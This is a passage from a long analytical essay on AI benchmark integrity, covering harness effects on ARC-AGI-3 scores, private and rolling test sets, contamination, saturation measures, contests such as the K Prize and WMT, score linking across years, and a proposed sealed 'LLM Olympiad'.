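In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, in both kinds of harness. It used games that it doesn't publish. In the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the developer built for the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six levels of reasoning effort:

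| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's launch announcement used the 99.9% score, the best of six. Choosing the best score added little, because the six average 98.3%. The choice of harness made a 37-point difference. The run that scored 99.9% was also cheaper, costing about $19,000, while the run that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000.

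Many people then compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW had published the comparison too. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, in which Astra got 62.7%. Astra's score in that harness was still eight times Sol's, but the misleading comparison combined the effects of a new harness and a new model.

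ARC Prize uses the Standard result to compare models because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. If each company used its own harness, a higher score could come from a better model or from better software around it. ARC Prize also thinks a future system with human-level general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

OpenAI argues that using the same harness for every model can still be unfair to some of them. It trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, and its products preserve that reasoning. A harness that deletes it may hurt these models more than models trained to write everything down. It also tests them in a setup that few customers would use. The Provider Adapter result is therefore the relevant one for someone who wants to know what Astra can do in practice.

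If developers can choose their own harness, a company could try fifty and publish the best result, or write one that contains hints about the games. This probably doesn't explain Astra's score, because keeping a model's reasoning and summarising long records are general features of OpenAI's products, and they worked on games that OpenAI had not published or tuned them on. But a rule that allows any harness would still allow these practices. ARC Prize now reports both results with labels, which is sensible as long as people only compare scores with the same label.

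### Declaring one system

NIST dealt with this by making each group name one primary system before the group saw any scores. Under a modern version of the rule, a company would declare one model and one harness, and the evaluator would publish the result whatever it was.

NIST could insist on this because everyone took the test in the same week, and it could shut out a group that ignored the rules from the next one. AI companies release models when they are ready and decide when to have them tested. A company can say that a disappointing version was only an experiment and enter a better one a month later as a new model. Outsiders can't easily tell whether that is true. Arena has one similar rule, that a company can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun, but by then the company may have tested twenty versions privately.

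Evaluators also need the companies' cooperation to test unreleased models. Arena has a further reason to be careful because it earns its revenue by selling evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses, as it stated under its previous name (LMArena, 2026). Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones* reports that this revenue reached $100 million a year in June 2026, and that investors later valued the company at $3.1 billion. This isn't evidence that Arena favours its customers in the rankings. But a strict limit on private tests would restrict something those customers find useful, and a company that disliked the limit could keep its next model off the leaderboard until the model was already famous.

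## Private test sets and what they do not protect

Companies train on so much of the web that evaluators can't reliably keep a published test out of the training data, but evaluators can keep the test private. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, advertised a session on private benchmarks by claiming that contamination "becomes impossible by design" if no model has seen the test. This is true only under the strictest secrecy, which few tests of commercial models achieve. Even then, a developer can overfit to the scores it receives, train its model for the test's format, or report the best of many attempts.

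### Grades of secrecy

The mildest form of secrecy is to publish the questions and hide the answers. CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, keeps its solutions on an official grading server. A model can't have memorised unpublished solutions, but its developer can read the problems, pay physicists to solve them and train on the results, much as a group could have done with MS MARCO's questions.

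A semi-private test hides the questions too, but the tester has to send them to the developer's servers. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, compare this with the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Students forget most of what they read in the exam room, whereas a company that hosts a model receives the full text of every question and could store it. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the company trains on those questions.

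For a fully private test, the developer gives the evaluator a program or the model's weights, and the evaluator runs it on a computer without an internet connection so that the questions can't leak during the test. Most leading companies don't share their weights, so their models can't take this kind of test without a special arrangement, such as a double-blind evaluation.

Testers often call both of the last two kinds "private". Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks language models, lists several private tests in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, but these are semi-private because the company reaches most of the models through their providers' online interfaces.

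Grading exposes parts of the answer key as well as the questions. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google grade AA-Briefcase, a private test made up of long office projects. Artificial Analysis sends these models the task and the criterion for passing with each submission, so the three companies' servers receive both. An OpenAI model has also graded AA-Omniscience, a private test of factual knowledge, since August 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). This doesn't mean that the companies trained on the material. But developers whose models don't serve as judges never receive it, so the test isn't equally secret from all competitors.

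### ARC-AGI, FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro

ARC-AGI-2, a 2025 collection of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, has three test sets of 120 puzzles each. One is public, one is semi-private and used to test commercial models, and one is fully private and used for a contest on Kaggle, where entrants' programs run without internet access. The foundation made the three sets about equally hard for people. If a model does much better on the public set than on the others, overfitting or a leak is therefore a more likely explanation than a difference in difficulty.

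Four competitions on the earlier ARC-AGI-1 between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private puzzles, and entrants received about 10,000 scores on them. The answer to a puzzle is a whole grid of colours, so a majority vote of random guesses would not work, but entrants could still keep whatever changes raised their scores. Even if they had fixed all 10,000 programs in advance, the formula for that case would guarantee only that every program's score was within 25 points of its true accuracy, because there were so few puzzles.

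FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, raised the question of who may see a private test. OpenAI funded it and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed this funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, but a company can keep such a promise and still use the test to choose between versions of a model.

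Epoch AI also withheld some answers from OpenAI. In the hardest tier, OpenAI had the solutions to 28 of 48 problems. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, the model solved 5 of those 28 (18%) and 10 of the other 20 (50%). Overfitting would have produced the opposite pattern. But the difference is about 2.4 standard errors, so the withheld problems were probably easier for this model. That could hide a modest advantage from having the other solutions. Scores from other companies' models on both sets of problems would show how much easier the withheld ones were.

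SWE-bench Pro, from Scale AI, has 731 public problems, 858 held-out problems and 276 problems from the private code of start-up companies. The public and held-out problems both come from open-source projects. Scale AI doesn't disclose which repairs it picked for the held-out set, but the repairs themselves are on the web, where a model can learn them. Only the problems from private code have answers that are not on the web.

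When the benchmark came out in 2025, GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the public problems and 14.9% of the commercial ones. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% and 17.8%. Leaked answers may explain part of these drops, but so may differences between start-ups' code and open-source code, and this comparison can't separate the two. Comparing the public part with the held-out part would be a better check for adaptive overfitting, because both come from the same kind of project, but a poor one for contamination, because both sets of answers are online.

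### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis combines about ten tests into one number, the Intelligence Index. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that private material made up 40% of version 4.2, double the share in version 4.1, and said the aim was to prevent gaming. It counts a test as private if either the questions or the answers are secret. The share rose to 45% in version 4.3 and, in October, to 60% in version 5.

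IT之家 reports that the best closed model led the best open-weight model by 3 points in version 4.3 of the index and by 12 in version 5. The site concludes that the new version removed the part of the scores that came from optimising for public questions. If developers of open-weight models had trained on public tests more than developers of closed models had, we would expect the gap to widen in this way. But the index also changed in other ways, and so did the models.

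The gap had already changed by more than this while the private share stayed the same. In June, the leader scored 60 and the best open-weight models scored 44, a larger gap than the one that opened in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A month later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored 57 and narrowed the gap to 3 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

The 12-point gap also depends on which models are compared. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, but Moonshot AI had not yet released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. The best models with released weights scored 32, 26 points below Claude Opus 5.5.

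Following the same models from one version to the next removes the effect of new releases. The April scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and the later ones from the company's other announcements:

| Model | Weights | Version 4, April | Version 4.1, June–July | Version 4.3, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 60 | 55 | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | closed | 57 | 46 | |
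| Kimi K2.6 | open | 54 | 43 | |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | 52 | 44 | |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | open | 54 | 42 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | | 60 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | | 59 | 47 |
| Kimi K3 | open | | 57 | 42 to 47 |

The range for Kimi K3 is 42 to 47 points, based on its place in the ranking. In version 4.3, Artificial Analysis put it below six closed models, the lowest with 47 points, and above another open-weight model with 42.

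GPT-5.5's lead over the best of the three open-weight models grew from 6 points to 11 between versions 4 and 4.1. Artificial Analysis described that revision as a shift towards tasks for agents and did not mention private tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model, lost 11 points. So changing the type of task can widen the gap, and can lower some closed models' scores as much as those of open models.

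The private share more than doubled between versions 4.1 and 4.3. Claude Fable 5 lost 10 points and GPT-5.6 Sol lost 12. Among the open-weight models, Kimi K3 lost 10 to 15 points and MiMo lost 16. The open-weight models may have lost a little more, which fits IT之家's explanation. But version 4.3 also had harder coding tasks, which could have lowered MiMo's score more because it was a weaker model. In version 5, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 32, at least 10 points lower than in version 4.3.

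If public tests had been inflating the open-weight models' scores, those models should trail the most on private tests. IT之家's results for single tests in version 5 don't show this:

| Test | Weight | Private? | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | no | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 37% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | no | GPT-6 Astra, 63% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 34% |
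| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | yes | Gemini 4 Argon, 25.7% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 28% |

The site calls the gaps on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science the most glaring, and both tests are public. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult academic questions, accounts for about 3 of the 12 points between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, another public test, Kimi K3.1 Pro came first with 67%. That is weak evidence of overfitting to a public test, because it is only one developer's success on one test.

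The FrontierCode 2.0 test raised the private share from 45% to 60%. Claude Opus 5.5 came first on it, but DeepSeek's model did slightly better than Google's Gemini 4 Argon. An open-weight model had also done well on the private tasks in version 4.3. On AutomationBench-AA, which has 657 unpublished office tasks, Artificial Analysis measured 62.2% for GLM-5.3 and 68.5% for the leader, GPT-6 Astra.

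Version 5 also seems to spread scores out for reasons unrelated to leaks. Users can set how much effort a model puts into a task. Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores at different settings were 20 points apart in version 4.3 and 29 points apart in version 5, and the spread for GPT-6.1 Sol rose from 10 to 20 points. A model has the same training data at every setting, so contamination is an unlikely explanation. More probably, the new tasks are longer and harder, so extra effort helps more. This wouldn't explain the whole change in the gap between open and closed models, since doubling a 3-point gap gives only 6 points.

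Artificial Analysis changed the secrecy and the difficulty of the tests together, so the index can't show whether private questions exposed inflated scores. A better experiment would test open and closed models on public and private questions from the same source, and compare how much each model's score drops on the private ones.

### Saturation and overfitting

A test is saturated when the best systems' scores are so close together near the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between them. A score is overfitted when it is higher than the system would get on new data. Either problem can occur without the other.

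Keeping a test set private can prevent leaks from inflating scores, but it can't ensure that the scores distinguish between strong models. Suppose a chemistry exam leaks, and five models with true accuracies from 50% to 75% each gain several points. All of their scores are too high, though they may still rank the models correctly. Secrecy could have prevented this. But if five models each get 97% on a secret exam by their own ability, their scores are accurate and still don't show which model is best. Secrecy can delay this saturation only if models reached the top partly by overfitting.

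Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They took the scores of the best model, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and compared the difference with its estimated standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m)

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the five models are tied and approaches 0 when their scores are far apart. The researchers called an index of 0.7 or more high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, including 14 with an index of at least 0.9.

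The count depends heavily on m. The ordinary formula for the standard error sets m to the number of questions, n, but Akhtar and colleagues used √n so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate the results. On a 1,000-question test where the best model scores 90% and the fifth scores 86%, setting m to √1,000, or about 32, gives an R of 0.49 and an index of 0.79, which counts as high saturation. Setting m to 1,000 gives an R of 2.8 and an index below 0.001, which counts as very low. Under the usual assumptions, then, 1,000 questions are still enough to distinguish the two models.

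To check how much this choice mattered, the researchers repeated the analysis using n. Only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, but their order from least to most saturated changed little. The work is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

The index also measures only whether the top scores are close together, so it would be high even if the five best models all scored about 30%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and a later advance in models can end it. The conference slides *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI as an example.

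The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 43% among those less than two years old to 55% among those over five, but this trend was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated. A larger test has a smaller standard error, which gives a larger R for the same difference in scores.

The researchers found no significant difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and concluded that private test sets do not prevent saturation. Their evidence is thin, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If privacy halved the chance of saturation, from 48% to 24%, two or more of four private benchmarks would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, and the comparison would suggest that privacy had no effect.

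The conclusion is probably still right, because models keep improving. GPT-6 Astra scored over 98% on ARC-AGI-3's unpublished games when it used OpenAI's own memory features. Akhtar and colleagues also suggest that developers learn what a private test is like without seeing its questions, and optimise for that. Hiding the questions does little to stop this kind of training on the test task. The researchers couldn't measure how much it contributed, because they compared benchmarks at one point in time and could not observe how companies trained their models.

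Saturation need not be bad. If every model gets nearly everything right on a valid test, the models can do the task and the test has served its purpose. Fixing a saturated test takes harder questions or more of them, whereas fixing a leaked test takes new questions, which can be no harder than the old ones. Artificial Analysis addressed both problems in September 2026, when it removed GPQA Diamond, a public science test, as saturated and added AA-Briefcase, which is private and has much longer tasks.

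### What to hide and what to publish

Truong and colleagues argue that benchmark owners should keep a test's content private and make its design public. The content is the questions, the answers, the marking rules and the method of combining marks into a score. The design is a description of what the test is supposed to measure, with evidence that it does so. Their main example is the SAT, whose owner keeps the current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

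The case for hiding test content draws on models from economics. In one, by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, an employer rewards a worker for two tasks, and the worker knows better than the employer which is easier. If the employer announces how much each task counts, the worker can concentrate on the easier one. If the employer instead says that chance will decide which task counts more, a worker who dislikes risk will put effort into both. For a benchmark, this would mean hiding how much each part contributes to the final score, so that a developer couldn't neglect coding to gain points in mathematics.

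Braverman and Garg consider a test on which people can pay to get a better score than they deserve. For example, a developer might train a model to answer in the style the marker prefers. The test's value is its accuracy minus what people spend on such changes. They show that maximizing this value requires some randomness in the results. A hidden set of questions that keeps changing supplies this randomness, because the same model could get a different score next time. This makes a small expected gain less worth spending money on.

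These models support secrecy only under their assumptions. The first assumes that the developer dislikes risk, but a company that badly needs a headline might prefer to gamble on one skill. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that openness can be better if developers respond to a test by really improving. Someone who knows exactly what a good translation requires can work on that. The models also concern where developers direct their effort. The argument from memorised answers is simpler and does not depend on attitudes to risk.

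Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, put a similar question to a simulated market. Six imaginary companies develop models over 40 rounds, and 51 groups of customers choose between them. Each model has six abilities, such as reasoning, coding and knowledge, and each of 13 benchmarks gives them different weights. In simplified form:

benchmark score = sum of (ability × the benchmark's weight for it)

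customer satisfaction = sum of (ability × the customer's need for it)

The simulation compared scores on each benchmark with the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match it. When language models made the companies' decisions, switching from public to private tests narrowed the gap between the two on 10 benchmarks and widened it on three. When simple programmed rules made the decisions, the gap narrowed on nine and widened on four.

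The gap widened when the private questions gave more weight to skills the models were already good at. Suppose a medical test is meant to be 65% knowledge and 35% reasoning, and a model scores 50 on knowledge and 70 on reasoning. Its overall score is 0.65 × 50 + 0.35 × 70 = 57. If the private questions happen to weight the two equally, the score rises to 60, although the model is no more useful to doctors. This happened with the simulation's benchmark for clinical reasoning.

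The widening follows from how Dave and colleagues modelled privacy. In the simulation, a private test differs from a public one mainly in its weights, and those differences stand in for memorised questions, practice for the task and everything else. When the researchers kept the weights the same and changed only the reporting, the consistent pattern disappeared. They describe the simulation as a source of hypotheses and say a real test is still needed. The counts also depend on whose satisfaction the researchers measure, and four of the 13 results reverse for customers who care most about safety.

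The simulation shows a weakness in the advice to hide a test's content. Truong and colleagues count the method of combining marks as content, so they would keep it secret, although Truong is also a lead author of the simulation. If the owner hides both the questions and their weights, outsiders can't tell whether a private medical test has become mostly a reasoning test. Artificial Analysis hides many of its questions but publishes its weights and marking instructions. Readers can then see what makes up the score, even though companies can also aim at the most heavily weighted tests.

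### Errors, small samples and trust

Outsiders can't correct the questions in a private test because they can't see them. OpenAI's reviewers found the faults in SWE-bench Verified because its tasks and checks were public. For the same reason, OpenAI could audit the public part of SWE-bench Pro in July 2026, but only Scale AI, or someone it lets in, can audit the rest. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* says that Humanity's Last Exam, the public test on which HLE-Diamond is based, is known to have many problems. Private tests may have just as many that outsiders don't know about.

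In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Experts had written and checked the problems, but far fewer people could inspect them than can inspect a public test. Wrong reference answers usually lower scores, as do the faulty checks in SWE-bench Verified. They can also distort comparisons, because a better model will more often be marked wrong for a correct answer.

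Private tests also tend to be small, because experts have to write the questions and the owner can't ask the public for help. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks. For a score of 28%, the standard error from the choice of tasks is up to √(0.28 × 0.72 / 132), or 3.9 points, so DeepSeek's 2.3-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon could easily be due to chance. Artificial Analysis runs every task three times, which reduces the effect of luck on individual attempts but not the effect of having only 132 tasks. Its version of CritPt has 40 problems, so a score of 30% could have a standard error of 7 points.

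Adding questions would help with this, but it would cost more and expose more material every time someone tests a commercial model. Truong and colleagues say that owners have to keep replacing hidden questions or limit how often anyone sees them. That makes a private test more like an evaluation campaign, with the same continuing expense. An owner who replaces the questions also has to show that the new ones are as difficult as the old ones, or readers will mistake distribution shift for progress or decline.

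Finally, a reader has to trust the test's owner, who could make mistakes, favour a customer or share the questions without anyone noticing. Truong and colleagues note that Scale AI sells training data to AI companies and also ranks their models on private tests. Even if nobody passes on a question, the same people may write similar tasks for both purposes, which would give Scale AI's customers an advantage. Publishing the test's design doesn't remove this problem, because a description of the questions can be accurate even if a competitor has seen the questions.

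## Tests written after the model is fixed

A private test is useful only while everyone who handles it keeps it secret. But a question written after a model's training ended can't have been in the training data, whoever sees it later. The evaluator can also publish the question after the test so that outsiders can check the answer key.

Writing a test after a model is fixed guarantees only that the model was not trained on exact copies of the questions. In February 2025 Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine-learning researcher, searched the web for problems from that month's American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. He found close versions of several in old forum posts. The contest's problem writers had probably reinvented them without knowing.

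New questions don't stop a model from learning a test's format. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and a model trained on decades of past exams will have learned what kinds of problem lead to such answers. New questions may also be harder or easier than last year's.

### Rolling benchmarks

A rolling benchmark keeps adding new questions. LiveCodeBench, for example, collects problems from programming contest sites and records when each one appeared, so an evaluator can test a model using only problems newer than its training data. The 2024 LiveCodeBench paper reported that some of DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on problems from September 2023 onwards, roughly when the models came out. This suggests that the models had trained on earlier problems.

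The newest models have the fewest usable test problems, because only problems published after a model's training data ends can be used. LiveCodeBench collected about 400 problems in its first year, or 33 a month. At that rate, a model whose training data ended two months ago could be tested on about 66 problems, and a score of 50% would have a standard error of 6 points. Models with different training cutoffs are also tested on different problems unless the evaluator uses only problems published after the latest cutoff.

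LiveBench covers more subjects and takes its questions from recent sources. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) points out that such benchmarks neither freeze the entries nor make everyone use the same harness, so a developer can still try many settings and report the best result.

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, automated the writing of questions. Their ArxivRollBench takes passages from each half-year's arXiv preprints, in eight fields, and turns them into multiple-choice questions in which a model must reorder shuffled sentences, fill gaps with the right sentences, or choose the next sentence. After testing the models, the researchers publish the questions and retire them. They also built 32 versions of one question set from the same papers. A small Llama model's scores across these versions had a standard deviation below 1 point,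 so the random choice of passages matters little.

A half-yearly test is new only for models that were finished before its papers appeared. The first edition used papers uploaded between April and September 2024, but the researchers also tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2, which came out in 2025 and could have been trained on those papers.

Liang and colleagues also wanted to measure how far public tests overstate a model's ability. For a public test and a new one in the same field, their "rugged score" is

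2 × (public score − new score) / (public score + new score)

A model that scores 70% on MMLU and 30% on ArxivRollBench would get 0.8. Liang and colleagues interpret high values as a sign of contamination, but a model that had never seen MMLU could also get 0.8, because answering a biology question and reordering sentences from a biology paper are different tasks. Some Phi and Qwen models had values above 1, which the researchers describe as overestimation of more than 100%, although the score is not a percentage.

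In the second edition, Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with 44.3%, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.2% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0%, far below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four options. For the first edition, Liang and colleagues had limited answers to 50 tokens, or a few dozen words. If they kept that limit, models that reason at length before answering would have run out of space. That would explain the low scores, and it would be a fault in the test harness, which writing new questions does not prevent.

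### Contests and the K Prize

Mathematics contests produce new questions every year. MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich, runs models on contest problems as soon as they become public. It found strong signs of contamination in scores on the 2024 AIME, which had been online for a year by the time many models were tested on it.

In March 2025 the same researchers gave leading models the six problems of the USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release. The models had to write full proofs, which human judges marked. They scored below 5% on average, though several did well on the AIME, which asks only for short answers. Both sets of problems were new, so the difference came from the Olympiad's harder problems and the need to write proofs. That July, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

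However, contests have few problems. The two AIME exams have 30 in total, so a score of 80% has a standard error of 7 points.

The K Prize, founded by the computer scientist Andy Konwinski, used this method to test programming. Teams submitted their programs by 12 March 2025, and the organisers then built the test from software faults that people reported on GitHub after that date. The winner of the first round solved 7.5% of the problems. At the time, the best public scores on SWE-bench were about 75% on the Verified version and 34% on the full one.

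Leaked answers may not explain the whole difference, because the two scores came from different systems. K Prize entrants had to use open-weight models on limited hardware without internet access, whereas the best SWE-bench scores came from large commercial models with elaborate software around them. The new problems may also have been harder. Konwinski said he did not yet know how much of the difference was due to contamination. To find out, someone would have to run the same systems under the same conditions on old and new problems.

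D. Sculley and colleagues at Kaggle, which hosted the K Prize, argue in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that contamination is the most serious problem in testing generative AI. They want the field to treat competitions as the standard for rigorous testing, because organisers have spent years guarding against entrants who try to cheat for money. They have an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the K Prize supports part of it. Its cutoff date and offline computer protected the test better than a promise not to train on the questions would have. However, the best commercial models could not take part, so the competition did not show how good they were.

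### WMT in 2025 and 2026

The translation campaign WMT still works much as NIST's did. Its 2025 test included news from February 2025, social media posts from March and April, and a story that an amateur author published in April (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Professional agencies translated these texts for the test. The organisers compared 60 systems. Participants submitted 36 of them, and the organisers ran the other 24, which were commercial services and language models.

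The source texts were on the web before the submission deadline, so a participant could have trained on them. The organisers chose two Japanese stories partly because a digital library had only just published them, but the stories date from 1938 and 1942. The new translations are the more secure part of the test.

WMT also faces a kind of overfitting that new texts can't prevent. Many systems now produce a large number of translations of each paragraph and keep the one that an automatic metric scores highest. Eleven teams in 2025 used a version of this technique, and some had trained their systems directly on one of the metrics in WMT's automatic ranking. If a system picks from 100 equally good translations, and the metric's chance errors are independent with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best-of-N formula puts the chosen translation's score about 7.5 points too high. A longer test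 doesn't reduce this error because it raises the score in every paragraph.

Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that the automatic ranking, which human judgments would replace, might favour such systems. It did favour Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system built on Tencent's Hunyuan model, which came first on the automatic measures in all but one language pair. Human judges placed it considerably lower and preferred Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 14 pairs.

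For most languages, the judges marked each error as minor or major and then gave the passage a score from 0 to 100. They often disagreed. Where several people judged the same passages, the correlation between their scores ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, and was only 0.23 for Chinese. Each system got about 400 judgments per language pair, so the average scores are more reliable than these correlations suggest, but the ranking of systems with close averages remains doubtful.

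In 2025, the organisers still used automatic metrics to choose about 18 systems per language pair for human judgment, so a good system with poor automatic scores might never have reached a judge. For 2026, WMT planned to have people assess every team's main system, apart from obviously broken ones, and to publish no preliminary automatic ranking. It also planned for judges to compare translations with one another. WMT released the test on 18 June, and translations were due on 2 July.

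Entrants can adapt to human judgment too. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system that compares its candidate translations in pairs and picks the one with the most votes. The paper reports that this matches human preferences much better than choosing by the usual metrics. If this is right, the method also gives users better translations, which choosing by a faulty metric may not do.

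### Linking scores from different years

In 2025 WMT used a program that predicts how hard a text is to translate, and kept the hardest news, speech and social media texts. This helped separate strong systems, but comparing the 2025 scores with those from 2024 does not measure progress.

One solution is to put some of the same secret questions, called anchors, in both tests. NIST's progress sets served this purpose in translation. Suppose that two yearly tests each have 1,000 new questions and share 200 anchors:

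| | New questions, 2025 | New questions, 2026 | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, tested in 2025 | 70% | | 60% |
| Model Y, tested in 2026 | | 66% | 68% |

Y scored 4 points lower than X on the new questions but 8 points higher on the anchors, so the 2026 questions were probably harder. A simple model gives each system an ability and each set of questions a difficulty, with p as the share of right answers:

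ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

For X, the left-hand side is 0.85 on the 2025 questions and 0.41 on the anchors, so the 2025 questions were easier than the anchors by 0.44. For Y, it is 0.66 on the 2026 questions and 0.75 on the anchors, so the 2026 questions were harder than the anchors by 0.09. The 2026 questions were therefore harder than the 2025 ones by 0.53. Adding this to Y's 0.66 gives 1.19, which corresponds to 77%, so Y would have beaten X by about 7 points on the 2025 questions.

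The anchors are the weak point. There are only 200, so the standard error of the 8-point difference is up to 4.8 points, and the improvement could be chance. They are also old questions, and any that leak will make the new test look harder than it is. If Y had memorised a tenth of them, its accuracy on the rest would be 64.4%, and the estimate of 77% would drop to about 74%.

Organisers can compare an old model with a new one without reusing questions by running both on the new test. If X scored 58% on the 2026 questions, Y's 66% would be a lead of 8 points, with a standard error of about 2. X could not have trained on those questions. But companies withdraw old models, and a current test harness may not suit a model built for an earlier harness.

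With results from many models and tests, statisticians can estimate everything at once. In item response theory, a method from educational testing, the probability of a right answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The tests still need some models or questions in common. Otherwise, the same scores could come from weak models on easy questions or strong models on hard ones. The formula also assumes a single kind of ability, so it can mislead if one year's test has much more coding than the next.

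### The LLM Olympiad

Cruz and Aji, at the university MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi, propose an occasional contest in which even the type of task stays secret. It would work like this:

1. Organisers publicly ask for difficult tasks without naming subjects. Each proposal explains the scoring, the source of the data and the expected cost of running it.
2. A small committee chooses a varied set, checks it for overlap with existing material and looks for loopholes. It then seals the tasks and scoring code in an encrypted file.
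3. It publishes the file's hash, a short string calculated from its contents. Changing even one character would change the hash, so outsiders can later check that nobody altered the file.
4. A public syllabus sets out the format of questions and answers, limits on time and length, and the rules for scoring.
5. Developers submit their models and can't change them after a deadline.
6. The organisers run every model in one harness, then publish the scores and later the tasks, code and harness.

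The proposed schedule allows four to six weeks for collecting tasks, four for choosing and sealing them, four to six for submissions and one or two for testing. People would write the tasks before developers freeze their models, so the protection depends on keeping the tasks secret for at least a month, whereas the K Prize's problems did not exist at its deadline. The hash would show that the file had not changed, but not whether someone had leaked its contents.

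The plan repairs several weaknesses of the first DARPA speech test:

| | DARPA test, 1987 | Proposed LLM Olympiad |
|---|---|---|
| Task | known in advance | secret until scoring, but with a public syllabus |
| Questions | new recordings of sentences from a list both groups had | new tasks in a sealed file |
| Changes to the system | forbidden after seeing the test, but with broad exceptions | forbidden after the deadline |
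| Running the test | each group on its own computers | organisers, though closed models stay on company servers |
| Scoring | each group with its own software | one scoring program for everyone |
| Afterwards | groups reuse the sentences to compare methods | anyone can inspect and reuse the tasks and code |

Cruz and Aji would hide more than DARPA did with its surprise languages, since developers would not know whether a model would have to extract facts, solve problems or do something else. This secrecy is the proposal's best defence against training on the test task. It would weaken as organisers published past tasks, because developers could practise on them and learn what kinds of task the committee likes.

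A single harness would stop developers from choosing their own settings, but it could also favour some models. The sample syllabus allows 30 seconds per question and 1,000 characters per answer, so a model that needs several minutes of reasoning would fail questions it could otherwise solve. Cruz and Aji cite a corrected version of GSM8K as evidence for a common harness, but it supports checking the benchmark's answers, which a common harness doesn't do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected version.

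The pilot would have five to ten tasks with 100 to 500 questions each. Suppose the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 15 points. With eight tasks, the average difference has a standard error of 15/√8, or 5.3 points, however many questions each task has. Cruz and Aji accept that such a contest would cover only a small part of what models can do, and recommend reporting each task separately.

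### Writers, money and entrants

The contest would need people willing to write good tasks and keep them secret. Cruz and Aji propose rewarding them with public credit, awards and a citable publication, and would normally bar task authors from entering a model in the same round. This rule would exclude many of the people best qualified to write tasks, because they work for AI companies. Others can instead sell similar questions to those companies as training data.

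WMT gives an idea of the money and labour involved. Running Gemini 2.5 Pro on WMT's main 2025 test cost about $250, the highest of the organisers' estimates for language models. The reported judging times for 14 language pairs add up to roughly 2,100 hours, not counting the translators' time. Cruz and Aji prefer tasks that a program can mark, which would be much cheaper but would exclude most writing and translation. WMT's sponsors, which pay for much of its human work, include Google, Microsoft, Cohere and Tencent, all of which build translation systems.

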